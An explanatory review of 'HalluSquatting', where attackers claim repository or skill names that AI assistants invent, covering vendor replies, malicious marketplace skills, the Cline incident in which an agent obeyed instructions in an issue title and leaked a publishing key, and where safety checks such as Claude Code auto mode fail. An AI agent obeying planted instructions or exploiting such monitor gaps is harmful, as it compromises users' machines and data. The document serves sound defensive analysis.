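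Unit 42 then watched for registrations of the domains on the list. The article describes six that criminals used. They registered five between 23 and 51 days after a model first produced the name, although one of the five had a previous owner. The sixth was already in use 11 months before the model produced it. The sites included a copy of a postal service's online marketplace that collected payment details, and a page that offered a malicious Android app.

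The evidence is weaker than Unit 42's conclusion that criminals are "actively weaponizing" invented domains. The six addresses combine a brand with an ordinary word such as "login" or "business", and criminals were inventing addresses like these long before language models existed. In the sixth case, for example, the criminals thought of the name on their own, or at least without Unit 42's models. With so many names on a watch list, some will match a criminal's choice by coincidence. To show that the models made a difference, Unit 42 would have to compare the list with equally plausible names that no model had produced, which the article doesn't do.

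One of the criminals had used an AI coding assistant to build the fake marketplace, but this doesn't show that the assistant suggested the address. Unit 42 also gives no evidence that an AI tool sent anyone to the six sites. The sites were designed to deceive people, and Unit 42 reports no instructions for agents on them. The study does show that a model can predict some of the addresses criminals will register, which is useful for blocking them early.

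A campaign called PhantomRaven, which distributed malicious packages, provides better evidence of a link with AI. The security company Koi first described it in October 2025 and connected its package names with slopsquatting. Root.cz calls it one of the first large, publicly described campaigns in which researchers recognised that pattern. If Koi is right, criminals have exploited names that AI models invent, but they did so with packages, which don't need to take over anyone's AI agent.

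The Pandex study found the case that most resembles HalluSquatting. Clerk, a company whose software handles user accounts and logins, had published a file with instructions for AI agents to run a package nobody had registered. By the time Pandex checked, someone had registered the name and put malware in the package. Clerk corrected the file after the researchers warned it. According to Xakep, the company said that agents that already had a program of that name from Clerk's own plugin were safe, but others could have installed the malware.

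In this case, a criminal owned a wrong name that AI agents were likely to request. It isn't known whether the malware infected anyone, according to Mondo's *Popularni AI agenti uhvaćeni u opasnom propustu*. The agents would have got the name from Clerk's documentation rather than guessing it, so a better-informed model would have been just as exposed.

### Malicious skills

Criminals have also published large numbers of malicious skills, some of them on ClawHub, the marketplace that the researchers used. Koi found 341 among the 2,857 skills then on ClawHub, or about 12%. By 16 February 2026, the company had found 824 among more than 10,700, or less than 8%, according to an update to Koi's *ClawHavoc*.

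The security company ESET (2026) examined 900,000 skills from several popular collections between March and May. It classified more than 3,000 as malicious and about 25,000 more as suspicious. Malicious skills made up about 0.3% of the total, far below Koi's share. The two companies looked at different collections and probably used different criteria, so the lower figure doesn't mean that ClawHub had become safer.

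Infosecurity Magazine reports that ESET's count of malicious skills had risen from about 600 during the reporting period. Without knowing how many skills ESET had examined at the start, it is impossible to say how much of the increase came from more criminal activity and how much from a larger sample.

Spira and colleagues rightly cite the 824 malicious skills as evidence that an attacker could publish one in practice. Unit 42's researchers found five malicious skills still available for download between February and May, so some got past ClawHub's screening even after the marketplace strengthened it. But these counts don't measure how long the average malicious skill stayed online or how many people installed one, and the botnet argument depends on both.

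Nobody seems to have checked how many of the malicious skills had names that assistants produce by mistake. Koi's examples include fake PDF tools, fake LinkedIn and WhatsApp integrations, and fake security scanners, which attract people by promising something useful. HalluSquatting would instead catch people who had already chosen a different, genuine skill.

### Botnets that involve AI agents

At least one company, DataDome, which sells protection against automated traffic, has reported a real botnet made of AI agents. *How Threat Actors Turned OpenClaw Into a Scraping Botnet* describes criminals taking over servers running OpenClaw and using them mainly for scraping, the bulk copying of information from websites. They collected prices and product listings from travel companies and retailers. They also tried to break into accounts or commit payment fraud.

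The criminals got in because many owners had put OpenClaw on the open internet without requiring a login. This resembles Mirai much more than HalluSquatting, since the attackers searched for badly secured machines and didn't need an assistant to get a name wrong or download anything.

DataDome doesn't give the number of machines, and its method leaves some doubt about whether they were all hijacked. The company used internet scans to find servers that looked like OpenClaw, then searched for them in its customers' traffic. That would identify OpenClaw servers that were scraping websites, but the scrapers may have set up some of those servers themselves. DataDome notes that such servers are cheap and quick to set up, which appeals to criminals who want disposable equipment.

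A more striking case involved Cline, one of the six coding assistants in the July paper. An attacker put hostile instructions in the title of a problem report on GitHub. An AI agent that sorted incoming reports read the title, followed the instructions and exposed the key that Cline's developers used to publish new versions. The attacker then released a tampered version of Cline, and for eight hours anyone who installed or updated the assistant also got OpenClaw on their computer. People downloaded the tampered version about 4,000 times before the developers withdrew it, according to an account quoted by LWN (2026), a news site about Linux and free software.

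The Cline attack involved no wrong names, and the attacker installed a legitimate program instead of a bot. But it shows that software for AI users can reach thousands of computers within hours, so the scale the researchers have in mind is plausible. It also weakens their assumption that an attacker will find a popular resource too hard to tamper with. An AI agent with access to the publishing key made the tampering easy, and the attacker reached everyone who wanted Cline, not just those whose tools got the name wrong.

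In another case, a criminal used Gemini CLI to run eight clinic computers. The tool was following the criminal's instructions and nobody had hijacked it, so the case isn't evidence for HalluSquatting, even though Gemini CLI is one of the tools in the paper.

### No confirmed case

None of the known cases involves both a criminal who owned an invented name and an agent that fetched the resource planted under that name and followed its instructions.

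| Case | Did an AI invent the name? | Did agents fetch it? | Did a criminal own it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package name in 237 projects | Almost certainly | Probably, a few times a day | No, Eriksen registered it first |
| Names in websites' files for AI agents | Unknown | Yes, a few dozen times | In one known case |
| PhantomRaven packages | Koi thinks so | Unclear | Yes |
| Web domains on Unit 42's list | A model produced the same names | No evidence | Yes, in six cases |
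| Malicious skills on ClawHub | No evidence | Unclear | Yes |
| Hijacked OpenClaw servers | No wrong name involved | No | Not applicable |

The lack of a confirmed case is some reassurance, particularly as the attack requires little skill and has been public since July, but an attack would be hard to recognise. A victim would find an ordinary bot, and the planted software would probably have worked as expected. Xakep notes in connection with the Pandex study that security programs detect only a trusted agent downloading a package from a trusted site. To identify the cause, an investigator would need a record of the assistant's commands and would have to notice that one of them named the wrong repository owner. By then, the attacker could have deleted the repository.

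GitHub and ClawHub are in a better position to find out. They could take names that models are known to invent, check which accounts have registered them and count the downloads. This would also provide the demand figures missing from the July paper, but neither seems to have published the results of such a search.

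## What did the companies reply, and whose flaw is it?

Most of the companies that answered the researchers said the attack fell outside the rules of their security programmes. But ClawHub agreed that invented names put users at risk, Google passed the report to a product team, and Cline said it would consider adding warnings.

The researchers printed the companies' replies in their paper. They had sent several of their reports to bug bounty programmes, which pay outsiders for finding security flaws in a company's products.

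| Company | Reply in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 4 February | Sees no security risk in GitHub.com and blames models and assistants |
| Cline | 4 March | Will consider warnings or other safeguards |
| Cursor | 23 March | Excludes attacks that involve running untrusted instructions |
| Google | 22 April | Filed a bug and left the product team to decide on a fix |
| OpenAI | 6 May | Excludes problems with what a model writes |
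| OpenClaw | 6 May | Closed the report because a trusted user installs the skill |
| Anthropic | 7 May | Excludes hallucinations and other companies' products |
| xAI | 7 May | Excludes model problems and referred the team to its safety address |
| ClawHub | 16 May | Accepts the risk and is studying several changes |
| NanoClaw | 23 May | Sees no vulnerability because its container held the damage |

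ZeroClaw had not yet answered a report that the team sent on 15 May.

"Out of scope" means that a programme won't pay for a report or handle it, though the company may still consider the problem real. Anthropic and xAI both gave the researchers another address for problems with models. xAI's safety team replied on 19 May with what looks like a standard message, saying it was processing such reports. The paper records no answer from Anthropic's second address. GitHub rejected the report more firmly than either company, saying it did "not present a security risk". Google's reply was more welcoming, but it didn't promise a fix or confirm that one was needed.

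### Who knew before publication

The researchers say on their project website that they told the affected application vendors, model companies and marketplaces before publishing. SecurityWeek and The Hacker News repeated this. But their paper lists Windsurf and Copilot among the vendors the researchers still "intend to inform".

The paper may have been out of date. The latest reply it reports came more than six weeks before publication, and its sentence about the remaining vendors is unfinished, with empty brackets where names should be. The researchers may have contacted Windsurf and the Copilot team in June, but they have published no reply from either, so the website's statement is hard to check.

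Copilot is an odd omission, because GitHub makes it. GitHub knew about the attack by early February, five months before publication. Its reply dealt only with the GitHub.com site and attributed the risk to models and the behaviour of coding assistants, without mentioning that GitHub sells one.

The team's ethics board had approved the experiments in advance, with separate plans for repositories and skills. The researchers decided not to release the harmful skill they had built, even with the other research materials, because it worked so well. They say they also removed technical details an attacker could copy directly. But they published many of the invented names, which companies can use to check their systems but criminals can also read. They argue that publication is justified because the AI tools are already public and a criminal could carry out the attack without the researchers' help.

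### Why bug bounties exclude it

A bug bounty suits a fault that one company can reproduce and repair. HalluSquatting involves a model, a hosting site and an assistant, which often belong to different companies, and each company can say that its part works as intended. GitHub, for example, wrote that creating a repository under an available name is "expected behavior", and that the attacker bypasses none of its controls and needs no access to the victim's repository.

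Anthropic's rules separately exclude nearly every part of the attack: hallucinations, flaws in other companies' applications, and "dependency hijacking", which means taking over a name that other software relies on. OpenAI, which replied through the bug-bounty company Bugcrowd, makes an exception if a model's output verifiably affects the security of a service its programme covers. That exception was little help because the damage in the researchers' tests occurred on a user's computer, through another company's assistant.

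There are sensible reasons for such exclusions. Anyone can get a language model to make something up, and a company that paid for each example would presumably get more reports than it could handle. It would also struggle to tell when it had fixed the problem, since the same request can produce a different answer the next time. But the exclusions also mean that nobody has to deal with an attack that combines several excluded parts.

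OpenClaw replied that it doesn't treat prompt injection alone as a vulnerability. It counts an attack as one only if the attacker also gets around a separate protection, such as an approval prompt or a sandbox. OpenClaw said the researchers had not identified any code that allowed this.

Johann Rehberger disclosed a different kind of flaw in GitHub Copilot in August 2025. Hostile text could make Copilot change its own settings and turn off the approval prompts. Microsoft could patch this because one product had failed to protect one specific control. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of security vulnerabilities, which has no entry for HalluSquatting. The Hacker News notes that HalluSquatting has no single vulnerability to patch.

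OpenClaw has also treated a fault in ClawHub downloads as a vulnerability. According to GitLab's April advisory, *GHSA-3vvq-q2qc-7rmp* (2026), OpenClaw could install plugins from ClawHub without enforcing a check that the files were intact. The developers could fix this by enforcing the check, but that would not stop HalluSquatting, because a planted skill arrives exactly as the attacker published it.

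These distinctions help developers decide what to patch, but they are a poor guide to how much harm an attack can do. In the researchers' tests, an outsider gained control of the terminal without the kind of flaw that OpenClaw's policy requires. The policy also fits poorly with OpenClaw's security programme page, where the company states that "Nothing is out of scope" and lists hostile content in fetched documents as a risk.

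### The model or the assistant?

The criminal who plants the files is to blame for the attack. The companies disagree about who should prevent it. In its reply, GitHub pointed first to the model, which produces the wrong name.

The tests of Cursor CLI offer some support for this, since Claude Opus 4.5 did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the same instruction. That suggests model companies can do a lot about the problem, particularly by training models to look up names they don't know.

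But training can't teach a model who owns a project that doesn't exist yet, and the model can look up the owner only if the assistant provides a search tool. Anthropic could also fairly say that the report was about other companies' products. That argument would be weaker for Claude Code, Anthropic's own assistant, which recommended an invented skill in a separate study.

Google makes both Gemini CLI and the Gemini model that the researchers tested in it, so it had nobody else to refer them to. It was also the only one of the four model companies to file a bug, though the product team may have decided to do nothing about it. This is only one case, but it fits the idea that a report gets further when one company controls more of the system.

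ClawHub said that an assistant turning a request into the wrong name is a "client-side" problem, distinct from a failure of the marketplace's own checks. For repositories, this is the most convincing of the positions. The assistant has both the user's request and the model's command, and it can require a lookup before running the command. An update to Cursor CLI greatly reduced the errors for some requests, apparently without a change of model.

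Cursor replied that its programme excludes cases where a user asks the AI to run untrusted instructions, including "asking it to clone an untrusted repository". That exclusion is reasonable when a user picks a dubious project and tells the assistant to run it, but it doesn't fit Dana's case. She asked for the real Quillbarrow, and her assistant chose the untrusted repository by supplying the stranger's account name.

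Cline wrote that hallucination and prompt injection are risks in any use of language models. This is true, but Cline's developers, not a model company, chose to let the assistant run Python commands without asking. They offered to consider warnings, which at least recognised that the assistant could do more.

NanoClaw's developers, by contrast, regard the researchers' results as evidence that their own design is necessary. They assume that anyone who gains access to an agent can take everything it can reach, so they isolate each agent from the others and from the host computer. This limits the damage, since losing a container is much better than losing a whole computer. But a personal assistant is useful because it can reach the user's messages and accounts, and an attacker can also reach anything available inside the container. The design also doesn't stop the assistant from installing the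 wrong skill.

### The marketplace or the user?

A marketplace can see who registers each name, and it can protect the users of every assistant by refusing a dangerous name. The Python registry PyPI already blocks many invented names under its rules. Only GitHub and ClawHub could remove a planted resource for everyone.

GitHub's defence is stronger than ClawHub's. GitHub users routinely publish projects with the same name under different accounts, so a matching name isn't a sign of an attack. GitHub also can't predict every owner that a model might invent. It may still be able to act on the names that researchers have already found, but the errors begin outside its site.

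ClawHub contributed more to its own problem, because its naming system and guidance file played a part in the errors. It also accepted more responsibility than GitHub did. It replied that invented and altered names were "a supply-chain risk for agent ecosystems" and that it was considering reserving risky names, checking whether new skills' names are close to existing ones, and having assistants confirm they have the right skill before installing it.

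OpenClaw and its official marketplace, ClawHub, gave very different answers. ClawHub accepted the risk ten days after OpenClaw closed the report. OpenClaw's reason was that a "trusted operator" installs the malicious skill, and its policy treats whatever the skill does after that as part of the trust the user has placed in it.

This position has some merit. OpenClaw lets users add powerful software to their own computers but can't guarantee that every addition is safe. Users decide how much access to give the assistant and whether to let it act without approval. They can also look up the exact name of a skill before asking for it, and The Hacker News advises them to treat any name an AI supplies as a guess.

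However, the user in this attack did not choose to trust the attacker's skill. Even someone who copied the exact title from ClawHub's catalogue could have ended up with a stranger's software. Under OpenClaw's policy, the installation counts as the user's decision, even though the assistant installed a different skill from the one the user asked for.

The researchers also reject relying on users to supervise their agents or avoid agents that fetch outside material. They call this increasingly impractical, since people already use such agents widely and developers keep making them more autonomous. They direct their recommendations at assistants and marketplaces.

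For repositories, the developers of the assistants seem mainly responsible for preventing the error, with some help from GitHub and the model companies. For skills, OpenClaw and ClawHub share the responsibility because together they control the install process and the names.

### Does screening stop a planted skill?

ClawHub disputed one part of the researchers' argument. It said registering an invented name is not enough to carry out the attack, because the marketplace automatically reviews and scans uploads and blocks downloads of malicious ones.

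The checks are fairly extensive. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, ClawHub examines a skill's instructions, files and declared permissions. Its own system, ClawScan, looks for risks such as prompt injection and unsafe commands, and also uses findings from other scanners, including one from the Chinese company Tencent. The checks mainly assess whether the skill's name, description, requested powers and contents are consistent with each other, so a skill that runs commands can pass if there is a good reason for it to do so.

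When OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would use VirusTotal, a service that scans files for malware, it said the marketplace would block malicious skills but keep suspicious ones available with a warning. Someone who asks an assistant to install a skill may not see a warning on a web page. The documentation also says that an audit is "not a guarantee".

The researchers concede that they never tested these defences, because they published only harmless copies. Their success rates for OpenClaw therefore apply only to a planted skill that has already passed ClawHub's screening.

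They argue that screening would not stop a determined attacker, citing the malicious skills that Koi found on ClawHub and work by the security company Trail of Bits, which got malicious skills past several marketplaces' scanners in June 2026. This is good evidence that some malicious skills get through, but it doesn't show what share do, and some of Koi's examples date from before ClawHub strengthened its checks.

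ClawHub is therefore right that the researchers did not demonstrate the full attack on its marketplace. But in its reply, ClawHub relies on the scanners to catch what its naming system lets through. An audit looks for signs that a skill is dangerous and can't tell which skill a user meant to install. ClawHub had no reason to call the researchers' harmless copies malicious, but it let the researchers claim the wrong names for them.

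ClawHub could settle much of the dispute by running harmful test skills through its scanners on a private copy of the marketplace and publishing the share they catch, but it doesn't appear to have done so. GitHub made no claim about screening in its reply.

### Since the paper came out

None of the companies seems to have commented publicly on HalluSquatting since July or announced a fix. TechRadar predicted that the remedies might take a while because separate parties need to cooperate on them. Google has not said publicly what became of its bug report, and Cline has not said whether it added the warnings.

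Some later changes to how OpenClaw and ClawHub install skills resemble those in ClawHub's reply, but the developers may have had other reasons for them.

ClawHub also has a procedure for disputed names. OpenClaw's *Org and Namespace Claims* says that staff can reserve a name, transfer it to another owner, redirect it to a different skill or hide a listing. These powers would be enough to deal with a planted skill, but somebody has to notice the problem and file a public claim with evidence. The developer of a genuine skill may never learn that assistants are requesting it under another name.

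ClawHub has had trouble enforcing its existing rules, too. It requires some plugins to carry a prefix that matches their publisher, so that outsiders can't pass their work off as official. eSecurity Planet's *Scope Squatting on ClawHub Exposes AI Supply Chain Risks* reports that ClawHub didn't apply this rule consistently, and that researchers found plugins with official-looking prefixes as a result. To enforce the rule, ClawHub only has to compare two names it already has. Stopping HalluSquatting would be harder, because ClawHub would have to predict which unclaimed names the assistants will request.

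## What would prevent it?

The most promising defence is to make AI tools look up a project or skill before they download it. This prevents the first of the two mistakes behind the attack, adds little overhead, and has the best support in the July paper. Because a lookup sometimes finds the wrong project, other defences are still worth having, but they have limits too. People approve most requests without much thought, containers don't protect the data inside them, and automatic screening misses some attacks.

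### Looking up the name first

Spira and colleagues recommend that developers make their assistants search before every download. Developers can give the model examples of plans in which it searches first. They can also have the assistant watch for words such as "install" in the user's request, and for downloads in the model's plan. Or they can change the download tool so that it won't run until the assistant has searched.

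Changing the tool is the strongest option, because a rule in the program's code applies every time, however the user words the request. Examples only make a search more likely, and the models in Cursor CLI often didn't use the search tool they already had. But coding assistants can also download a project by running an ordinary terminal command, so the rule would have to cover those commands too.

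The rule should also cover what the model does with the search results. Suppose Dana's assistant searches for Quillbarrow and finds the real owner, but then writes a command with a different owner. It has followed the rule but still downloads the wrong copy. The program could prevent this by comparing the owner in the command with the one from the search, a step the researchers don't mention.

A compulsory search might have prevented most of the wrong answers in the researchers' tests of different wordings on Cursor CLI. Of the 1,381 usable answers, 500 were wrong. If every run had included a search, and the extra searches had worked as well as the others, about 91 would have been wrong, a drop of just over 80%. This estimate is rough because the models chose when to search, so the true effect could be larger or smaller.

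Many of the remaining errors involved the project that shares its name with another. It would be safer for the assistant to show Dana both owners and ask which she means than to pick the more popular project. Answering takes her a few seconds, and the assistant only needs to ask when the name is ambiguous.

Users can also avoid the problem by giving the owner's name along with the project's, or by pasting the full address, so that the model doesn't have to guess. They have to find the address somewhere trustworthy, such as the project's own website. Users can't name the owner when an agent decides to download a project as part of a larger task, because they never specify the project themselves.

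A correct address doesn't guarantee safe software. When an attacker released a tampered version of Cline, people who downloaded it from the correct address still got the attacker's changes.

### Asking the user to approve commands

According to The Hacker News, the attack depends on an agent that fetches something and runs it "with no one checking". Asking a person for approval could stop the attack before the download or before the planted command runs. Spira and colleagues think relying on people for this is increasingly impractical, and data published since their paper mostly support that view.

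Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. Most of these requests are probably for safe commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code asks them to approve, so they seem to read plans much more closely than permission requests.

Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

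The testers had less reason to be careful than most programmers, since they were working in a test environment with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was promoting an automatic check to replace these requests. The low refusal rate is still discouraging, and the command in a HalluSquatting attack could look much more reasonable than the one the testers saw.

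Many people no longer see every permission request. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have either used the mode that skips these requests or told the program not to ask again about terminal commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start in that mode.

In an independent survey of 203 developers who use coding agents, *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) also found that 64% often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The share was 36% for using the internet or outside tools, the category closest to downloading a project, and 21% for reading passwords and other sensitive files.

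Developers who reviewed an agent's code carefully were not much more careful than other developers about approving its commands. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% often approved at least one kind of action without close review. The respondents were volunteers describing their own habits, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

Wu and colleagues also found that developers who knew about the risks weren't more cautious. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. A gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since frequent users might both hear about more problems and approve more requests. Warning users about HalluSquatting may therefore do little on its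 own.

Practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar requests and sometimes skipping the review when they were short of time. They may have kept approving requests more because of tiredness and deadlines than because they trusted the agent.

Approval might work better if assistants asked less often and gave people something useful to check. Dana can't judge much from a bare download command. She might stop if the request showed the owner's name and that the account was a week old. The high rejection rate for plans is some evidence that people respond to questions they can judge, but nobody seems to have published a test of a request like this one.

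### Isolating the agent

A sandbox, such as the containers that NanoClaw uses, limits the damage from an attack without preventing the download. If Dana's assistant runs in a container, she can delete the container after an attack, which is much easier than finding a bot that has installed itself on her computer. But the attacker can still take whatever is inside, including the code she is working on and any access keys she has given the assistant.

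To prevent a botnet, the sandbox also has to restrict network access. Otherwise, a bot inside the container could still take orders and flood a website with traffic. With the network restricted, the bot can't contact its operator, and the AI tool can't follow the planted instructions to send Dana's data to the attacker.

The network restriction has to cover every route out of the sandbox, including the web browser, which bypassed ZeroClaw's block in the July tests. A complete block makes the agent much less useful, because a personal assistant needs the internet for most tasks and a coding assistant needs it to download a project. One compromise is to let the coding assistant download the project, then turn off the network before anything in it runs.

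Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but a lot of work to maintain. Someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer breaks the isolation. That may explain why some people prefer to run the agent without a sandbox and turn off approval requests, which takes no effort but leaves them unprotected.

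OpenClaw has an optional sandbox. Without it, the assistant's tools run directly on the user's computer, according to OpenClaw's *Sandboxing*, which also warns that the sandbox is "not a perfect security boundary". In OpenClaw's June documentation, the version that uses Docker, a program for running containers, had no network access by default, but this only helps people who turn the sandbox on.

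### Unique names

Spira and colleagues also suggest that sites such as GitHub require every project to have a unique name. GitHub could remove owners' names from addresses, or keep them and refuse any project name that another owner already uses. An attacker could then register the wrong owner's account but couldn't publish a project called Quillbarrow there.

Requiring unique project names would disrupt how people use GitHub. Programmers often fork a project, which means copying it to their own account, usually under the same name. Outsiders normally contribute by changing their copy and then asking the original owner to accept the changes. If names had to be unique, every contributor would have to rename their copy. Many unrelated projects also share ordinary words as names, and removing owners from addresses would break a vast number of existing links. The researchers don't discuss these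 problems.

Unique names would also go to whoever registered them first. A squatter could claim a promising name before the genuine developer published anything, forcing the developer to negotiate for it or choose another.

The objection is convincing because the rule would inconvenience millions of people to correct an error that assistants can mostly avoid with a search. A narrower rule might be worthwhile. GitHub already labels forks made with its own copying feature and links them to the original, so it could review only new projects that share a name with a currently popular project and lack that label. Assistants could also read the label and follow the link to the original before downloading a fork.

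Install names on ClawHub used to be unique, but the marketplace has since let different publishers use the same name. Including the publisher in the name can help people recognise a genuine skill, provided the marketplace checks who the publisher is.

Those checks can fail. *package management namespaces* (2026) gives the example of Maven Central, a registry of Java packages where publishers can use a web domain they own as their name. Maven Central checks who owns the domain when the publisher first registers. If the domain later expires, somebody else can buy it and may be able to claim the publisher's name.

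ClawHub's rule that a plugin's prefix must match its publisher also had gaps. Manifold Security found 557 plugins with an owner's name as a prefix, according to eSecurity Planet. Of these, 23 used ClawHub's or OpenClaw's name but belonged to unrelated accounts.

### Reserved names and checks for similar ones

A marketplace can also reserve the names that models are likely to invent and redirect them to the real project. A user whose assistant used one of those names would get the right software without noticing the mistake. Companies similarly buy misspelled versions of their own web addresses to guard against typosquatting.

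Reserving names works best when the errors are concentrated on a few of them. For the popular skill in the July paper, one reserved name would have covered 38 of the 40 requests. Repositories are harder, because the models gave many different answers, which often varied from one model to another. GitHub would also have to reserve account names that real people might want, and somebody would have to repeat the tests for each newly popular project and each new model.

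ClawHub already has some of the safeguards it would need. When a publisher renames a skill, requests for the old name go to the new one, according to OpenClaw's documentation. ClawHub's staff can also redirect a disputed name if someone files a claim. ClawHub would mainly need to find the risky names itself and reserve them before anyone complained.

ClawHub could also check whether a new skill's name is suspiciously close to an existing one. This could catch names in which the assistant had dropped a word. It would miss many of the errors that occur when a skill's title and install name differ, unless ClawHub compared new names with titles as well. On such a large marketplace, many genuine names will also look alike, so ClawHub would need people to review doubtful cases or accept sometimes blocking an honest publisher.

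ClawHub also prohibits publishers from flooding its search results with near-identical skills and from republishing someone else's skill without permission, according to OpenClaw's July documentation. The second rule would cover a planted copy of a genuine skill, but it only helps once somebody has noticed the copy.

### Screening what the agent reads and does

Some assistants check downloaded text for hostile instructions before the model acts on it, and others check each command before it runs. Claude Code's auto mode does both. If a file or web page seems to contain an attempt to hijack the model, auto mode adds a warning for the model. A separate language model reviews risky actions and blocks those it considers dangerous or outside what the user asked for.

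The action check did much better than the human testers in Anthropic's experiment. It blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (89%), including 800 that a tester had approved. The testers stopped only six that the check had let through.

The check did less well on some other tests. Anthropic reports that an earlier version missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that Claude Code had attempted in real work, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary ones. In 2026, the safety company Apollo Research tested the check on examples designed to get past it. After Anthropic made improvements, the miss rate on those examples fell from 12% to 7%.

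Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts at each. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Assistant and model | Without the automatic check | With the automatic check |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude models resisted nearly every attack even without auto mode, so their impressive result gives little evidence about screening. The Codex result is more informative because OpenAI's check prevented about 70% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. OpenAI released a new version of the check shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so Codex may have improved since.

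HalluSquatting could be harder to catch than the attacks in these tests, because the planted instructions can pass for ordinary setup documentation.

The action check has a different weakness. It receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the text the agent has read. Anthropic acknowledges that if the user never mentioned an identifier, the check can't distinguish one the agent looked up from one it made up. HalluSquatting begins with a made-up identifier, so auto mode might let Dana's assistant download Quillbarrow from the wrong owner.

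Auto mode would have another chance to stop the attack when the assistant tried to run something. By default, it treats running code from an outside repository as a reason to block, and it is also supposed to block attempts to send private data elsewhere. But in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had detected the danger but wrongly counted it as something the user had agreed to. If Dana had just asked how to run Quillbarrow, the check could mistake that for agreement. There seems to be no published test of auto mode against HalluSquatting.

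Marketplaces can screen uploads too, which protects users of every assistant. But Trail of Bits needed less than an hour to get past several of their scanners in June, according to The Hacker News.

### Measures already in use

Every company in the table had introduced at least one relevant measure by early December 2026. Several of the measures predate the July paper. Each date is when the measure was known to be in place.

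| Company or product | Measure | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot | Approval requests, and an experimental sandbox from February | Users can skip the requests and must turn the sandbox on |
| Cursor CLI | More frequent searches in the April version | Some wordings still led to wrong names |
| Google's Gemini CLI | Conseca, an added safety check, by July | It reduces the risk without removing it |
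| OpenClaw | Publisher's name in the install command, by July | The model may guess the publisher |
| ClawHub | Scans of uploads, and redirects for renamed skills | Scanners miss some malicious skills, and an invented name may not be an old one |
| Claude Code | Auto mode as the default on most individual and team plans from August | The check may not notice an invented owner |

OpenClaw added the publisher to its install command soon after ClawHub told the researchers that it was considering improvements. OpenClaw's July documentation already listed the new form. ClawHub's interface for other programs still accepts some requests without a publisher, according to OpenClaw, so an assistant that hasn't adopted the new form might still send only a guessed name.

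OpenClaw has also changed how it treats doubtful skills, and the change may not be an improvement. In July, automatically installing a community skill that looked risky required a special setting to confirm that somebody had reviewed it. By October, OpenClaw still refused malicious skills, but for a doubtful one it displayed a summary of the security audit and then continued with the installation. When an assistant runs the command, the user may never see that summary.

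Users can set an installation policy. If the policy raises a warning, OpenClaw asks the person at the terminal to type the skill's name before it continues. This takes more thought than clicking "approve", but someone who doesn't realize they have the wrong skill may still type its name.
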